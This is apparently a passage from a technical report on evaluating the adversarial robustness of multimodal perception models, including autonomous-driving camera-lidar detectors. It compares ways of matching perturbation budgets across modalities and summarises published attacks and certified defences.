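| Fog | 2,048 in the attack's own unit | 68.4% |
| Snow | 2 in the attack's own unit | 65.6% |
| Gabor noise | 400 in the attack's own unit | 66.2% |

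Matching by the reference model's accuracy gives smaller sizes than the full-strength formula. On the [0,1] scale, the ℓ1 size matched to 8/255 is 600, whereas the formula gives 4,722 for a 224×224 image. For ℓ2, the reference accuracy is 72.6% at a size of 4.7 and 59.1% at 9.4, so the match for 8/255 lies between those sizes. The full-strength formula gives 12.2, which is above that range, and matching by volume gives 5.9, which is within it. One agreement is only weak support for matching by volume in other cases, but it shows that a reference model can be used to test a scaling rule.

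The calibration is approximate. At the largest fog size, the reference model is still 64.7% accurate, presumably because denser fog would confuse people too. The six reference accuracies add up to about 450 for fog and 356 for the JPEG attack, so a defense whose accuracies add up to 215 would score 48 against fog and 60 against JPEG. UAR corrects for the difference in difficulty, but it can't make the two sets of distortions equally severe.

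Developers of new image defenses can reuse the published reference values, so they need only six evaluations per attack and no training. For a multimodal model, testers would first have to train references against attacks on each input, with the other inputs clean. Because word budgets can only change by whole words, testers should start with the reference's accuracy at one and two replaced words, then adjust the image and audio budgets to match those accuracies.

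### MultiRobustBench

MultiRobustBench, a leaderboard for image defenses, tests each defense against several types of attack at a range of strengths, which reduces the risk that one convenient ε decides the result. The tester can then report a defense's average robustness and its robustness against the most damaging attack. Dai, Xiang and colleagues (2024) report in *Position* that the defense with the highest robustness against its most damaging attack scored only 3.3%.

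The worst case is the lowest accuracy in the set, so it requires no conversion between the budgets of different attacks. However, the 3.3% still depends on the attack strengths the tester includes. Adding a stronger version of any attack can lower the figure but never raise it, and a set that includes mild image noise and extreme warping will mostly measure resistance to warping.

An average has a different weakness in that it depends on which strengths the tester includes. Suppose a multimodal test includes six audio strengths and two text strengths. If the tester averages all eight accuracies, audio counts three times as much as text. Averaging within each modality first gives the two modalities equal weight, but the result still depends on whether the audio strengths run from 40 to 20 dB SNR or from 20 to 0 dB. UAR's calibration could help the tester choose strengths that cover a similar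 range of reference accuracies in both modalities.

### The circularity objection

Matching budgets by a reference model's accuracy can hide the weakness that the tester wants to find. Suppose the reference model has 90% clean accuracy, and the tester sets each budget so that accuracy falls to 70%. This might give budgets of 4/255 for images, 0.001 for audio samples and two replaced words for text. The tester can't then use these budgets to find which type of input the reference model is weakest on, because they were chosen to lower its accuracy equally on all three.

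The same problem affects models that resemble the reference. The reference's audio budget may be so small because the model relies too heavily on sound. A newer model trained from the same audio encoder could have the same flaw, and would also score about 70% on every type of input. With a reference that relies less on sound, the audio budget might be 0.01, and the newer model's accuracy could fall to 30%. If most models in a field share a weakness, matching budgets on a typical model will hide it.

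When budgets are matched on a reference model, the score measures how far another model departs from that reference. If a third model scores 78% on images, 61% on audio and 71% on text at the original budgets, it is 9 points weaker than the reference on audio and 8 points stronger on images. A developer who wants to know whether an update has made one input type more fragile needs this comparison, with the previous version as the reference. It doesn't show which input type an attacker should choose, because the attacker's options don't depend on the old model.

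The objection applies less to UAR because its reference accuracies come from models trained separately against each attack. They reflect how much accuracy training can preserve, not just the weaknesses of one undefended model. In the tests by Kang and colleagues, an ordinary ResNet-50 scores 24.9 against warping and 1.8 against the JPEG attack. The reference accuracies for those attacks add up to 402 and 356, so most of the gap between the scores comes from the ResNet-50's own accuracy.

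UAR is still partly circular, because a defense that uses the same training as the reference will score close to 100 on the attack it was trained against. One model trained against ℓ∞ attacks scored 89.1 on them, falling short of 100 mainly because the reference takes the best result from several training strengths. UAR also doesn't show how much harder one modality is to defend than another. If training can preserve 75% accuracy on images but only 25% on audio, a defense that achieves 60% and 20% scores 80 on both, although an attacker would succeed far more often on audio.

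Matching by human detection fixes what people notice and leaves the model's accuracy free to differ, so it doesn't force a tie of this kind. A tester who uses a reference model can repeat the calibration with several unrelated references to see how much the result depends on the choice. The tester should also publish the raw budgets and accuracies so others can recalculate the scores with a different reference.

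## Matching budgets by physical cause and attacker effort

When two sensors observe the same scene, a tester can limit what happens in the scene instead of what happens to each sensor's data. If someone dents a traffic cone by 2 cm, the camera image and the lidar scan both change, and geometry and optics determine by how much. Let z describe the event, for instance the position of every point on the cone's surface, and let Z be the set of events the attacker may cause. The model receives the image x′ and the point cloud p′:

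x′ = R_c(z), p′ = R_l(z), with z in Z

R_c and R_l are the camera and lidar readings that the event produces. The budget limits Z in centimetres or degrees, so the tester does not have to decide how many pixel levels equal a centimetre.

The geometry still determines how much image change corresponds to a given lidar change, and this ratio varies with distance. For a camera with a focal length of 700 pixels, a 2 cm sideways dent spans 2 pixels at 7 m and 0.4 pixels at 35 m. A 2 cm dent toward the lidar changes the measured range by 2 cm at both distances, but only about 1/25 as many laser pulses hit the cone at 35 m. No fixed pair of image and lidar budgets would follow this pattern. An all-source adversary with budgets large enough to cover every event in Z could also produce combinations of image and scan that no real object would cause.

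### One object, two sensors

*Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2021) applied this kind of limit to the perception models of two open-source driving systems, Baidu Apollo and Autoware. The attack started from a 3D mesh of an ordinary object and moved each vertex by at most ε along each axis. Rendering software then computed the camera image and the lidar returns from the same altered mesh. The object's colours stayed fixed, because unusual colours are conspicuous and hard to print accurately.

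They placed a 1 m traffic cone 7 m ahead of the car in 100 scenes from KITTI, a public driving dataset. An attack succeeded only if the camera model and the lidar model both missed the cone.

| Limit per axis (ε) | Average movement of a vertex | Success rate | LPIPS of the camera image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 cm | 3.28 cm | 100% | 0.06 |
| 1 cm | 1.51 cm | 93% | 0.05 |
| 0.5 cm | 0.54 cm | 76% | 0.05 |

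A vertex that can move up to 2 cm along each of three axes can move at most 3.46 cm overall, so the attack used nearly all of its budget. With a 0.5 cm limit, it used about 62% of the possible distance. The LPIPS score hardly changed while the success rate fell by 24 points, so an LPIPS budget on the image would barely have distinguished the three attacks.

The physical tests support the lidar half of this result better than the combination of camera and lidar. On a real road, a lidar model missed a printed 75 cm cube in 107 of 108 frames but detected a plain box of the same size in 84 of 99. Cao and colleagues tested the camera and lidar together on a model road, with a cone at 1:6.67 scale. Both models missed the altered cone at 18 of 20 positions and the ordinary cone at only one.

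At that scale, a 2 cm dent is 3 mm deep. The researchers enlarged the recorded point cloud to full size, which also enlarged the lidar's measurement errors. A 2 cm range error would become 13 cm on a full-size cone. The miniature test is therefore weak evidence that a lidar would register a 2 cm dent the way the simulation predicts.

### Shape has a limit, colour does not

In *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Multi-sensor Perception Systems in Self Driving*, Tu, Li and colleagues (2021) limited the size of a new object. They placed a mesh on the roof of a car and kept its vertices within 0.8 m of the centre along each horizontal axis and 0.5 m along the vertical one, so the object could be up to 1.6 m long and wide and 1 m high. This limit and the 2 cm limit on the cone are both lengths, but they can't be converted into each other because this one allows any shape that fits inside the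 box, while the cone limit allows only a slightly worn cone.

The attack could also choose the object's colours. Lidar models that use only point positions don't respond to colour, so the choice of colours affects only the camera, and the size limit doesn't restrict it. A shared cause makes the two budgets comparable only for the properties that both sensors register.

*Adversarial Attacks on Camera-LiDAR Models for 3D Car Detection* (Abdelfattah, Yuan and colleagues, 2021) tests a similar rooftop attack on two open-source detectors. Frustum-PointNet, a cascaded model, finds cars in the image and then examines the lidar points in those regions. EPNet, a fusion model, combines image and lidar features inside the network. The table gives the share of previously detected cars that each attack hid.

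| Object on the roof | Tu and colleagues, KITTI | Tu and colleagues, XENITH | Abdelfattah and colleagues, cascaded | Abdelfattah and colleagues, EPNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 5.68% | 5.06% | 24.39% | 5.45% |
| Lidar-only attack | 7.99% | 9.52% | 34.24% | 5.91% |
| Image-only attack | 26.06% | 42.81% | 42.8% | 48.64% |
| Combined attack | 32.76% | 43.15% | 55.60% | 63.19% |

As a control, Tu and colleagues used an object with random shape and colours, and Abdelfattah and colleagues used a plain grey sphere. On EPNet, the sphere hid 5.45% of cars and the lidar-only attack hid 5.91%, so almost the entire effect came from putting any object on the roof, and optimizing the shape added less than half a percentage point.

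The limits on the two streams were not comparable. In the EPNet tests, the lidar-only attack could change the object's shape within a box of 120 × 120 × 80 cm, but the object stayed grey. The image-only attack kept the object a sphere and could choose a colour for each of its 162 vertices, with no stated limit on how far the colours could depart from grey. Free colours did more damage than a free shape of this size, but the camera might not be the weaker input if the colours had to stay close to grey.

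The two models are also difficult to compare. For the cascaded model, the box was 80 cm on each side, less than half the volume allowed for EPNet. In the single-modality attacks on the cascaded model, the object appeared only in the data under attack, so the lidar-only object was missing from the camera image. The lidar-only test also used the cars' true image regions, whereas the combined test used regions from an image detector. The difference between 34.24% and 5.91% may well reflect the models' designs, as the researchers argue, but the test conditions also differed.

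For the cascaded model, even the choice of metric affects which input looks weaker. The image-only attack had the higher success rate, but the lidar-only attack reduced average precision on the easiest cars further, from 91% to 37%, compared with 51% for the image-only attack. On the cars that were hardest to see, the image-only attack reduced average precision more. Unlike the success rate, average precision also falls when a detector reports cars that aren't there.

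Tu and colleagues also trained their detector against the rooftop object. On XENITH, a dataset of city driving in North America, the share of attacks that hid a car or created a false one fell from 49.76% to 14.97%. Adding a module that filters noise from image features lowered it to 10.82%, and average precision on clean data fell only from 84.64% to 83.97%. They caution that this training may not protect against other kinds of attack.

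These attack results are historical, since they concern detectors from about 2021 and earlier. But *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 500 papers, still lists fragile multimodal fusion among the field's overlooked challenges.

### Certifying against a shared transformation

*COMMIT* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024) proves lower bounds on how well a camera-lidar detector performs under every event in a given range, instead of searching for successful attacks. In the two events it considers, a car ahead either turns by up to 30° or moves from 10 m to as far as 15 m away. A single number, the angle or the distance, determines the changes to both the image and the point cloud.

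Like ANCER, the method uses randomized smoothing. It adds Gaussian noise to both inputs and takes the median of the detector's confidence scores. For rotation, it divides the 60° range into 600 steps of 0.1° and tests 1,000 noisy copies at each step. Between the tested angles, the image can differ from the nearest tested one by at most M_x and the cloud by at most M_p, both measured with the ℓ2 norm. At any angle, the median confidence is then at least as high as the lowest q-quantile among the tested angles, where:

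q = Φ(−√(M_x²/σ_x² + M_p²/σ_p²))

Φ is the standard normal distribution function, and σ_x and σ_p are the noise levels for the image and the cloud. If M_x/σ_x is 0.6 and M_p/σ_p is 0.8, the square root is 1 and q is 0.16. The proof then has to use the 16th percentile of the noisy confidence scores instead of the median.

The formula adds an image term to a lidar term, so it again needs a scale factor for each modality, here the noise levels σ_x and σ_p. Huang and colleagues set both to 0.25 for rotation and 0.5 for shifting, although σ_x applies to pixel values and σ_p to coordinates. Doubling σ_p in the example would raise q to 0.24, which helps the proof, but noisier point clouds may also make the detector less confident. The noise levels affect how much the method can prove, but not which rotations the attacker may use.

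The researchers tested four detectors on 62 simulated scenes for each event. A detection counts if its confidence exceeds 0.8. A box counts as well placed if the volume it shares with the true box is more than half the volume the two cover together. The table shows the proven minimum share of scenes that meet each condition.

| Detector | Input | Detected, up to 10° | Detected, up to 30° | Well placed, up to 10° | Well placed, up to 30° |
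|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MonoCon | Camera | 76% | 76% | 0% | 0% |
| SECOND | Lidar | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| CLOCs | Both | 89% | 50% | 100% | 53% |
| FocalsConv | Both | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The camera and lidar detectors faced the same turning car, so no conversion between image and point-cloud budgets could have biased the comparison. The camera detector looks stronger when measured by confidence, but the lidar detector looks stronger when measured by box placement at angles up to 10°. Even with a common physical budget, the test has to define failure before it can show which sensor is weaker.

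A detector can also work well when its certified value is 0%. For rotations of up to 10°, FocalsConv kept its boxes well placed in every scene under the strongest rotation the researchers found, but the method couldn't certify the boxes in any scene. The noise added for the proof may partly explain the 0% for SECOND's confidence. Under attack, SECOND still detected the car in 19% of scenes without the noise, but in none with it. If the coordinates are in metres, noise of 0.25 shifts each point by about 25 cm along each axis.

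The guarantee holds with 95% confidence and assumes that within each small step, the image and point cloud change no more than they do between the step's endpoints. The researchers checked this assumption by experiment but did not prove it for all scenes.

### Separate causes for each sensor

Many attacks have a physical cause that affects only one sensor. In *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) simulated such attacks on five models that combine a camera with radar. They blurred or distorted the images to mimic dirt on the lens, vibration or an extra lens. In separate tests, they gave radar points false depths, removed points or added false ones. They conclude that the models are much more sensitive to the camera attacks.

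The camera and radar attack strengths have no common scale. For example, a 20-pixel blur kernel has no natural equivalent among radar depth errors of 50, 100 and 200%. The conclusion that camera attacks do more damage is still reasonable where the mildest camera attack does more damage than the strongest radar attack, because the ranking then holds however the tested strengths are paired. For the detector RADIANT, the mildest camera attack lowered mean average precision by 7%, and the strongest radar attack lowered it by 4%. For another detector, CRN, the figures were 6% and 8%, so a tester could reverse the ranking by pairing a mild blur with a 200% depth error.

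Even for RADIANT, the result applies only to the distortions tested. These follow preset patterns and aren't optimized to do the most damage. A few carefully placed radar points might do more harm than many random ones.

### Budgets by effort

When no single event reaches both sensors, a tester can match attacks by what they require of the attacker. *Fusion Is Not Enough* (Cheng, Choi and colleagues, 2023) makes this argument for camera-lidar models. Attacks on lidar had needed equipment such as laser diodes, photodiodes or industrial 3D printers, whereas anyone can print a patch to put in the camera's view. The researchers therefore attacked only the camera, even though lidar contributes more to these models' accuracy. On two of the six fusion models they tested, patches in the background lowered mean average precision from 0.824 to 0.353. Patches on a target object worked on all six models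 and lowered the object's average detection score from 0.728 to 0.156.

For an attacker, a cheap method that works is enough. A tester who wants to compare the sensors also needs to know what the same effort would achieve against the lidar. Let C_m(ε) be the lowest cost of causing a change of size ε in modality m. For a total cost B, the budget is:

ε_m(B) = the largest ε for which C_m(ε) ≤ B

Suppose, for illustration, that a printed patch costs €20 per square metre and that equipment that can insert up to 60 false lidar points costs €4,000. With €100, an attacker can print 5 m² but insert no lidar points. With €4,000, the attacker can insert all 60 points or print 200 m², far more than would fit on a car. The lidar budget jumps from 0 to 60 points at €4,000, while beyond a small sum the patch budget depends on the available surface rather than the cost. No constant scale factor s_m can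 therefore describe how either budget changes with spending.

Such a budget also goes out of date. If the price of the lidar equipment fell to €1,000, a test with B = €2,000 would allow 60 false points instead of none, and robust accuracy could drop sharply even though the model hadn't changed. The tester should record the date and source of the prices. The tester should also report the patch area and number of points as well as the cost, so that others can rerun the test under the old limits.

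Money is only part of an attacker's effort. Cao and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the full details of the perception model, which may be harder to obtain than a printed cone. Their cone was cheap to test only in miniature, since printing it at full size requires an industrial machine. A cost-based comparison that includes model access for one attack but not the other will favour the attack for which it is left out.

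A budget for spoofed lidar points should account for their positions as well as their number, because the equipment limits where they can appear. If the equipment's timing varies by 5 nanoseconds, the points scatter over about 75 cm along the laser ray, so the attacker can't reliably cause the 12 cm shift from the running example. A tester should measure this scatter on the equipment and sensor in question before allowing precise displacements.

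### Sensor noise as a unit

Measurement error, the previous section's yardstick for point clouds, can also be the scale factor s_m for each sensor. Suppose a camera's pixel values have a standard deviation of 2 levels out of 255 across repeated photos of a still scene, and a lidar's range readings have a standard deviation of 2 cm. An image budget of 8/255 is then four standard deviations, and the matching lidar budget is 8 cm along the ray. This is close to the 7 cm per axis that 8/255 allowed for the car in the running example, but the agreement depends on the assumed noise levels and the size of the car.

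The lidar figure would normally come from a datasheet or from repeated scans of a fixed target. A datasheet entry of ±3 cm may mean one standard deviation or a limit that nearly all readings meet. If the limit is three standard deviations, the noise unit is 1 cm, and the budget is a third of what it would be if 3 cm were one standard deviation. The entry may also describe the average offset from the true distance, not how much individual readings vary. Repeated scans avoid this confusion, but the tester should take them at the distances and on the surfaces that matter for the test.

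Noise units are easy to interpret for a single reading but not for a coordinated attack. If 100 lidar points on a door panel each have an independent error of 2 cm, their average has an error of 0.2 cm. Shifting all the points by 0.5 cm in the same direction moves each one by a quarter of a noise unit but moves the average by 2.5 times its error. A model that combines many points could respond to the shift even though no individual reading looks unusual.

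The traffic cone tests, which changed the cone's shape instead of the sensor readings, show the same gap between random and optimized changes as the snow attacks. Random movements averaging 3.35 cm per vertex hid the cone in 8% of scenes, while optimized movements averaging 0.54 cm, about a sixth as large, hid it in 76%.

This scale can also overstate the benefit of a less noisy lidar. If a new lidar has half the noise, the attacker's budget also halves, so robust accuracy may rise even though a real attacker can dent a cone as deeply as before. To compare old and new hardware, the tester should use the same budget in centimetres for both.

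### Audio and text

Some video and audio perturbations can share a physical cause. A cloth over a speaker's mouth hides the lips and muffles the voice, and a tester could limit the cloth's size and thickness. But most audio attacks add sound from a loudspeaker, which a camera doesn't register, and a printed patch makes no sound. For these attacks, the tester has to use effort, noise or the scales from the earlier sections instead.

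Text rarly fits any of these methods. One exception is a model that reads road signs, where the sign's paint affects both the image and the recognized words, so one physical limit can cover both. But a typed sentence has no physical shape, and a keyboard has no measurement error comparable to a lidar's. Measuring attacker effort doesn't help either, because replacing every word takes about as little effort as replacing one. Even a very small effort budget would let the attacker rewrite the whole sentence, so the tester still needs a separate limit on the number of edits or the change in meaning.

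## Bounding perturbations to several modalities at once

With a scale factor for each modality, a tester still has to decide how much of one budget remains after the attacker has spent part of another. One formula covers the all-source adversary, the budget-split adversary and the cases between them:

Σ_m (‖δ_m‖ / s_m)^q ≤ 1

Here ‖δ_m‖ is the size of the perturbation in modality m, measured in a norm or count that suits that modality, and s_m can come from any of the earlier rules. Each fraction is the share of that modality's full budget that the attacker uses. The exponent q ≥ 1 determines how the shares combine. To test a weaker or stronger attacker, the tester multiplies every s_m by the same λ.

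With q = 1, the shares add up to at most 1, which describes the budget-split adversary. As q grows, the largest share dominates the sum. In the limit q = ∞, the constraint only requires that no share exceeds 1, which describes the all-source adversary. With q = 2, the squares of the shares add up to at most 1. If the scale factors come from the equal-SNR rule, each squared share is proportional to the ratio of noise energy to signal energy, so the constraint limits the total of those ratios.

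| Constraint | Audio share left after spending 60% on the image | Equal shares for two modalities | Equal shares for six modalities |
|---|---|---|---|
| q = 1 | 40% | 50% each | 17% each |
| q = 2 | 80% | 71% each | 41% each |
| q = ∞ | 100% | 100% each | 100% each |

In the running example, an image budget of 8/255 and an audio budget of 0.0063 both give an SNR of 24 dB. An attacker who splits these budgets evenly under q = 1 gets 4/255 and about 0.003, and both SNRs rise to 30 dB. The last column matters when a tester compares models with different numbers of inputs. Under q = ∞, the attacker gets another full budget with each extra input, while under q = 1 the attacker has to divide a single budget among all the inputs.

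Published attacks commonly limit each modality separately, which is the q = ∞ form. *Band Together* (2026), for example, perturbs image and text embeddings to promote an item to many users, and requires ‖Δ_m‖ ≤ ε_m for each modality m. An attack with two full budgets can still use them poorly together. According to the paper, different groups of users drive the image and text gradients, so simply combining the gradients pulls the two perturbations in conflicting directions.

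### How far the loss can rise

The following derivation is the report's own, although it only combines a first-order approximation with Hölder's inequality, a standard result.

Near the clean input, the loss changes roughly in proportion to the perturbation. If g_m is the gradient of the loss with respect to modality m, the total rise is about the sum of the products g_m·δ_m. For a perturbation of fixed size, the largest possible product is that size times the dual norm of the gradient, ‖g_m‖*. The dual norm is the sum of the absolute gradient entries if the budget uses ℓ∞, and the gradient's Euclidean length if it uses ℓ2. An attacker who spends a share u_m = ‖δ_m‖/s_m can therefore raise the loss by V_m·u_m, where:

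V_m = s_m · ‖g_m‖*

This is the sensitivity of modality m, the approximate rise in loss from spending one full budget there. The attacker now has to choose the shares that maximize Σ V_m·u_m while keeping Σ u_m^q at or below 1. By Hölder's inequality, the maximum is:

(Σ_m V_m^p)^(1/p), where 1/p + 1/q = 1

For q = ∞, p is 1 and the result is the sum of the sensitivities. For q = 2, p is also 2 and the result is the square root of the sum of their squares. For q = 1, p is infinite and the result is the largest sensitivity. Suppose model A has sensitivities of 3 and 4 to its two inputs, and model B has sensitivities of 0.5 and 5.

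| Constraint | Rise for model A, V = (3, 4) | Rise for model B, V = (0.5, 5) | Model that looks weaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| q = ∞ | 7 | 5.5 | A |
| q = 2 | 5 | 5.02 | B, by a hair |
| q = 1 | 4 | 5 | B |

Model A has two moderate weaknesses, and an all-source adversary exploits both. Model B has one larger weakness, which matters more when the attacker has to choose between sources. The models' order of robustness switches at q ≈ 2.03. The comparison assumes that both models start with the same loss and that the same rise in loss causes each to make an error.

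The solution also shows how the attacker divides the budget. With q = 2, the shares are proportional to the sensitivities, so the attacker uses 60% and 80% of the two budgets on model A, but about 10% and 99.5% on model B. With q = 1, the attacker puts the whole budget into the more sensitive modality, so to first order a budget-split adversary does no more damage than a single-source adversary who picks the better modality for each input. If splitting does much more damage in a test, the loss must curve within the budget, or the modalities must interact.

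Inputs may interact when a model has redundant ones. Suppose the loss rises only when both inputs change, by 10·u₁·u₂. Both gradients are zero at the clean input, so the formula predicts no rise. But an attacker who divides the budget evenly raises the loss by 2.5 under q = 1, 5 under q = 2 and 10 under q = ∞.

For this reason, a tester shouldn't use the gradients alone to choose the split. A simple alternative is to run an ordinary attack at several splits, with a separate limit on each modality, and keep the most damaging result. With two modalities and q = 2, image shares of 0, 50, 71, 87 and 100% leave audio shares of 100, 87, 71, 50 and 0%. A split between two of these might still do more damage.

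### Mixing two kinds of perturbation

Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, study a shared budget within a single modality. Their "affine" adversary alters an image in two ways, for instance by adding noise and rotating it, and uses a fraction β of the first perturbation's budget and 1 − β of the second's. This is the q = 1 constraint applied to kinds of perturbation instead of modalities. They compare this adversary with one that picks a single kind of perturbation for each image.

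The second attacker is a single-source adversary who can choose which modality to perturb for each input, which makes it stronger than an attacker who must use the same modality throughout. Suppose a model is 80% accurate under image attacks and 75% accurate under audio attacks. Its accuracy against the second attacker is 75% if the image attack succeeds only on inputs where the audio attack also succeeds, and 55% if the two attacks never succeed on the same input. A tester who reports the lower of the two single-source figures is therefore reporting the best case for the model.

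Tramèr and Boneh prove that an attacker on a linear classifier gains nothing by mixing two kinds of ℓp noise instead of choosing one, in line with the q = 1 result above. Mixing ℓ∞ noise with rotations and shifts can do more damage than either alone, even to a linear classifier, because the effect of a rotation isn't proportional to its budget. Half the permitted rotation may be enough to move an important feature away from the position where the classifier gives it the most weight, which leaves the other half of the budget for noise.

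The researchers tested this on models they had trained against the stronger of two attacks on each image. To combine noise with rotation, they drew random rotations and shifts within β times their full limits, ran an ℓ∞ attack on each transformed image with 1 − β times the full noise budget, and kept the worst case. On CIFAR-10, the full budgets were 4/255 for ℓ∞ noise, 2,000/255 for ℓ1 noise, and 30° of rotation with a shift of 3 pixels.

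| Dataset and perturbations | Accuracy if the attacker picks one kind per image | Accuracy if the attacker mixes them |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits, ℓ∞ noise and rotation | 83.8% | 62.6% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ noise and rotation | 65.7% | 56.0% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ and ℓ1 noise | 61.1% | 58.0% |

The MNIST model was 89.6% accurate under noise alone and 85.6% accurate under rotation and shifts alone. Letting the attacker choose between them lowered accuracy by less than two further points, but letting the attacker mix them lowered it by more than 20. Tramèr and Boneh consider the last row consistent with their linear result, although accuracy in that row still fell by 3 points.

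These figures also depend on how the test equates different kinds of perturbation. On CIFAR-10, noise of 4/255 counts as equal to a 30° rotation with a 3-pixel shift, because each uses up one full budget. If a tester considered 30° too generous and allowed only 15°, each degree of rotation in the mixed attack would use up twice as much of the budget.

### Certificates that count altered elements

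Trying out splits can't prove that no better attack exists. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) describe *MMCert* as the first certified defense for multimodal models. It gives each modality its own limit r_i on how many elements (such as pixels, 3D points or video frames) the attacker may alter, but doesn't limit the size of each alteration. Because the limits are separate, the attacker is an all-source adversary.

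The defense works as follows:

1. From each modality, draw k_i of its n_i elements at random, independently of the other modalities, and discard the rest.
2. Run the model on the remaining elements and record the label.
3. Repeat this N times and output the most frequent label.
4. From the votes, calculate a lower bound p_A on the probability of the winning label and an upper bound p_B on that of the runner-up.

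An attacker can affect a vote only if the random sample includes at least one altered element. If C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k elements from n, the share of samples that contain no altered element is:

ρ = Π_i C(n_i − r_i, k_i) / C(n_i, k_i)

In the worst case, the attacker takes a probability of 1 − ρ from the winner and gives the same amount to the runner-up. Apart from a small rounding correction, the prediction is therefore stable if:

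p_A − p_B ≥ 2(1 − ρ)

Wang and colleagues tested the defense on RAVDESS, a set of recordings of actors speaking with different emotions. Each 3.6-second clip has 108 image frames and 79,380 audio frames. They took 100 samples, keeping 5 image frames and 1,000 audio frames in each, and used a confidence level of 99.9%. With up to 8 frames altered in each modality, the defense guaranteed correct predictions on more than 40% of test clips.

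According to the formula, altering 8 image frames leaves about 68% of the samples untouched, and altering 8 audio frames leaves about 90%. Altering both leaves 61%, so the winning label's probability must exceed the runner-up's by at least 0.78. With 10 altered frames in each modality, the required lead is 0.93. Even a unanimous vote of 100 samples proves a probability of only about 0.92 for the winning label, which is too low to guarantee that lead, so certified accuracy fell to zero. At the same limit of 10, certified accuracy was above 40% when the attacker could only add frames and above 60% when the attacker could only delete them.

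Altering the same number of image and audio frames is a much larger attack on the video than on the audio. The clips have 30 image frames per second but 22,050 audio frames, a standard audio sampling rate, so each audio frame appears to be a single sample. Eight image frames cover about a quarter of a second of video, while eight audio samples cover about a third of a millisecond of sound. A guarantee against changes to eight of each therefore covers a fair amount of tampering with the video but almost none with the audio.

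The threat model limits each modality separately, but the certificate trades changes in one modality against changes in another. For small changes, −ln ρ is approximately the sum of r_i·k_i/n_i, which has the form of the q = 1 constraint with a scale factor proportional to n_i/k_i. With the RAVDESS settings, lowering the image limit from 8 frames to 7 lets the same vote certify changes to about four more audio samples. This tradeoff depends on how many elements the defense keeps, not on what people see or hear.

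The comparison method, randomized ablation, was originally designed for single images. Wang and colleagues extended it by merging all elements into one list and drawing 3,000 at random, so an image frame and an audio sample each count as one unit. Its certificate depends only on the total number of altered elements. With a limit of 8 alterations in each modality, it therefore has to cover any 16 alterations, including 16 image frames. About 46% of its random draws then include an altered element, compared with 39% for MMCert, and randomized ablation certified none of the clips. Part of MMCert's advantage thus comes from proving a narrower claim, which is the right one if the attacker faces separate limits.

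A second experiment shows how a defender can tune MMCert to the number of pixels an attacker is expected to alter in each modality. The model labelled the road in KITTI scenes from a colour image and a depth image, each with 465,750 pixels. The researchers kept 10,000 pixels in total and varied how many came from each image. The split made little difference when the attacker could alter equally many pixels in both images. When the attacker could alter more depth pixels, keeping fewer depth pixels worked better.

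The approximation for ρ explains both results. If the attacker can alter four depth pixels for every colour pixel, keeping 9,000 colour and 1,000 depth pixels gives a weighted sum of 9,000 + 4 × 1,000 = 13,000, while keeping 5,000 of each gives 25,000. The attacker therefore affects far fewer samples with the first split. With equal limits, the sum is 10,000 for both splits. For tests where the attacker could alter more colour pixels, the researchers switched to 4,000 colour and 6,000 depth pixels. Certified results for different ratios of limits may therefore come from different versions of the defense.

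### One norm over all inputs

Yang, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying and Enhancing Multi-modal Robustness with Modality Preference*, use a single norm for the whole input. They join the two modalities into one long vector x and define robustness as the smallest ‖x − x′‖₂ that takes the input to the model's decision boundary. They prove that this radius is at least:

(c₁ζ₁ + c₂ζ₂ + β) / √((c₁τ₁)² + (c₂τ₂)²)

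The margin ζ_m measures how clearly modality m's representation favours the correct class over the closest competing class, and c_m is the weight of that margin in the final decision. The term β is a constant difference between the two classes. The Lipschitz constant τ_m is the most that ζ_m can change per unit of change in the input. The paper calls the product c_m·τ_m the vulnerability indicator of modality m. If a model relies heavily on a modality that is easy to disturb, that modality's indicator makes up most of the denominator and the guaranteed radius shrinks.

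The squared norm of the joined vector is ‖δ₁‖² + ‖δ₂‖². This is the q = 2 constraint with s₁ = s₂, so one unit of video counts the same as one unit of audio. Neither the definition nor the bound includes a scale factor to adjust this. The theorem is still correct, but the radius depends on how the software scaled the inputs. As with the rescaled word embeddings earlier, multiplying the audio values by 10 and dividing the weights that receive them by 10 changes no prediction, but it reduces the audio's vulnerability indicator to a tenth. An audio indicator that was five times the video's would become half the video's.

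Dividing each input by s_m before taking the norm makes the choice explicit. The denominator becomes √((s₁c₁τ₁)² + (s₂c₂τ₂)²), and the radius becomes a strength λ that applies to both modalities. Each product s_m·c_m·τ_m has the same role as the sensitivity V_m, except that it is an upper bound instead of an estimate from one gradient.

The same assumption affects the paper's experiments on Kinetics-Sounds, a dataset of video clips with sound. The researchers attacked one modality at a time with an ℓ2 budget of 1.0. An ordinary model's accuracy fell from 64.3% on clean data to 61.6% when they attacked the video and 11.0% when they attacked the audio. Combining their training method with adversarial training raised accuracy to 76.2% on clean data, 69.8% under the video attack and 46.4% under the audio attack. The size of the gap between video and audio depends on treating 1.0 as the same amount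 of change in both.

Removing a modality requires no such conversion. The ordinary model was 48.0% accurate without video and 23.0% accurate without audio, which supports the claim by Yang, Wei and colleagues that it relies more on sound. Sound isn't necessarily easier to attack, though, because a model can depend on an input that is hard to disturb.

Gong, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Multimodal Negative Learning*, extend the definition to late fusion, where each modality produces its own class scores and the system averages them with weights w_m. Their bound has the same form, with w_m in place of c_m, and again has no scale factors. They also apply their method to image-text pairs, where a joint ℓ2 distance makes even less sense unless the text consists of embeddings. Their tests on these pairs add noise to the images and blank out text, so the results don't show whether a joint radius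 is meaningful there.

### A certified radius that depends on the units

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SAGG*, derive a similar certificate for models that encode each modality separately and combine the results with a linear classifier. SAGG itself is a training method that discards examples with a corrupted input, but the certificate applies to any model with this structure. For each modality, L_m is an upper bound on how much any class score can change per unit of change in the input. If the correct class leads the next by a given margin, the prediction can't change as long as:

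√(Σ L_m²) · √(Σ ‖δ_m‖²) < margin / 2

The margin is halved because the correct score can fall while a rival score rises by the same amount.

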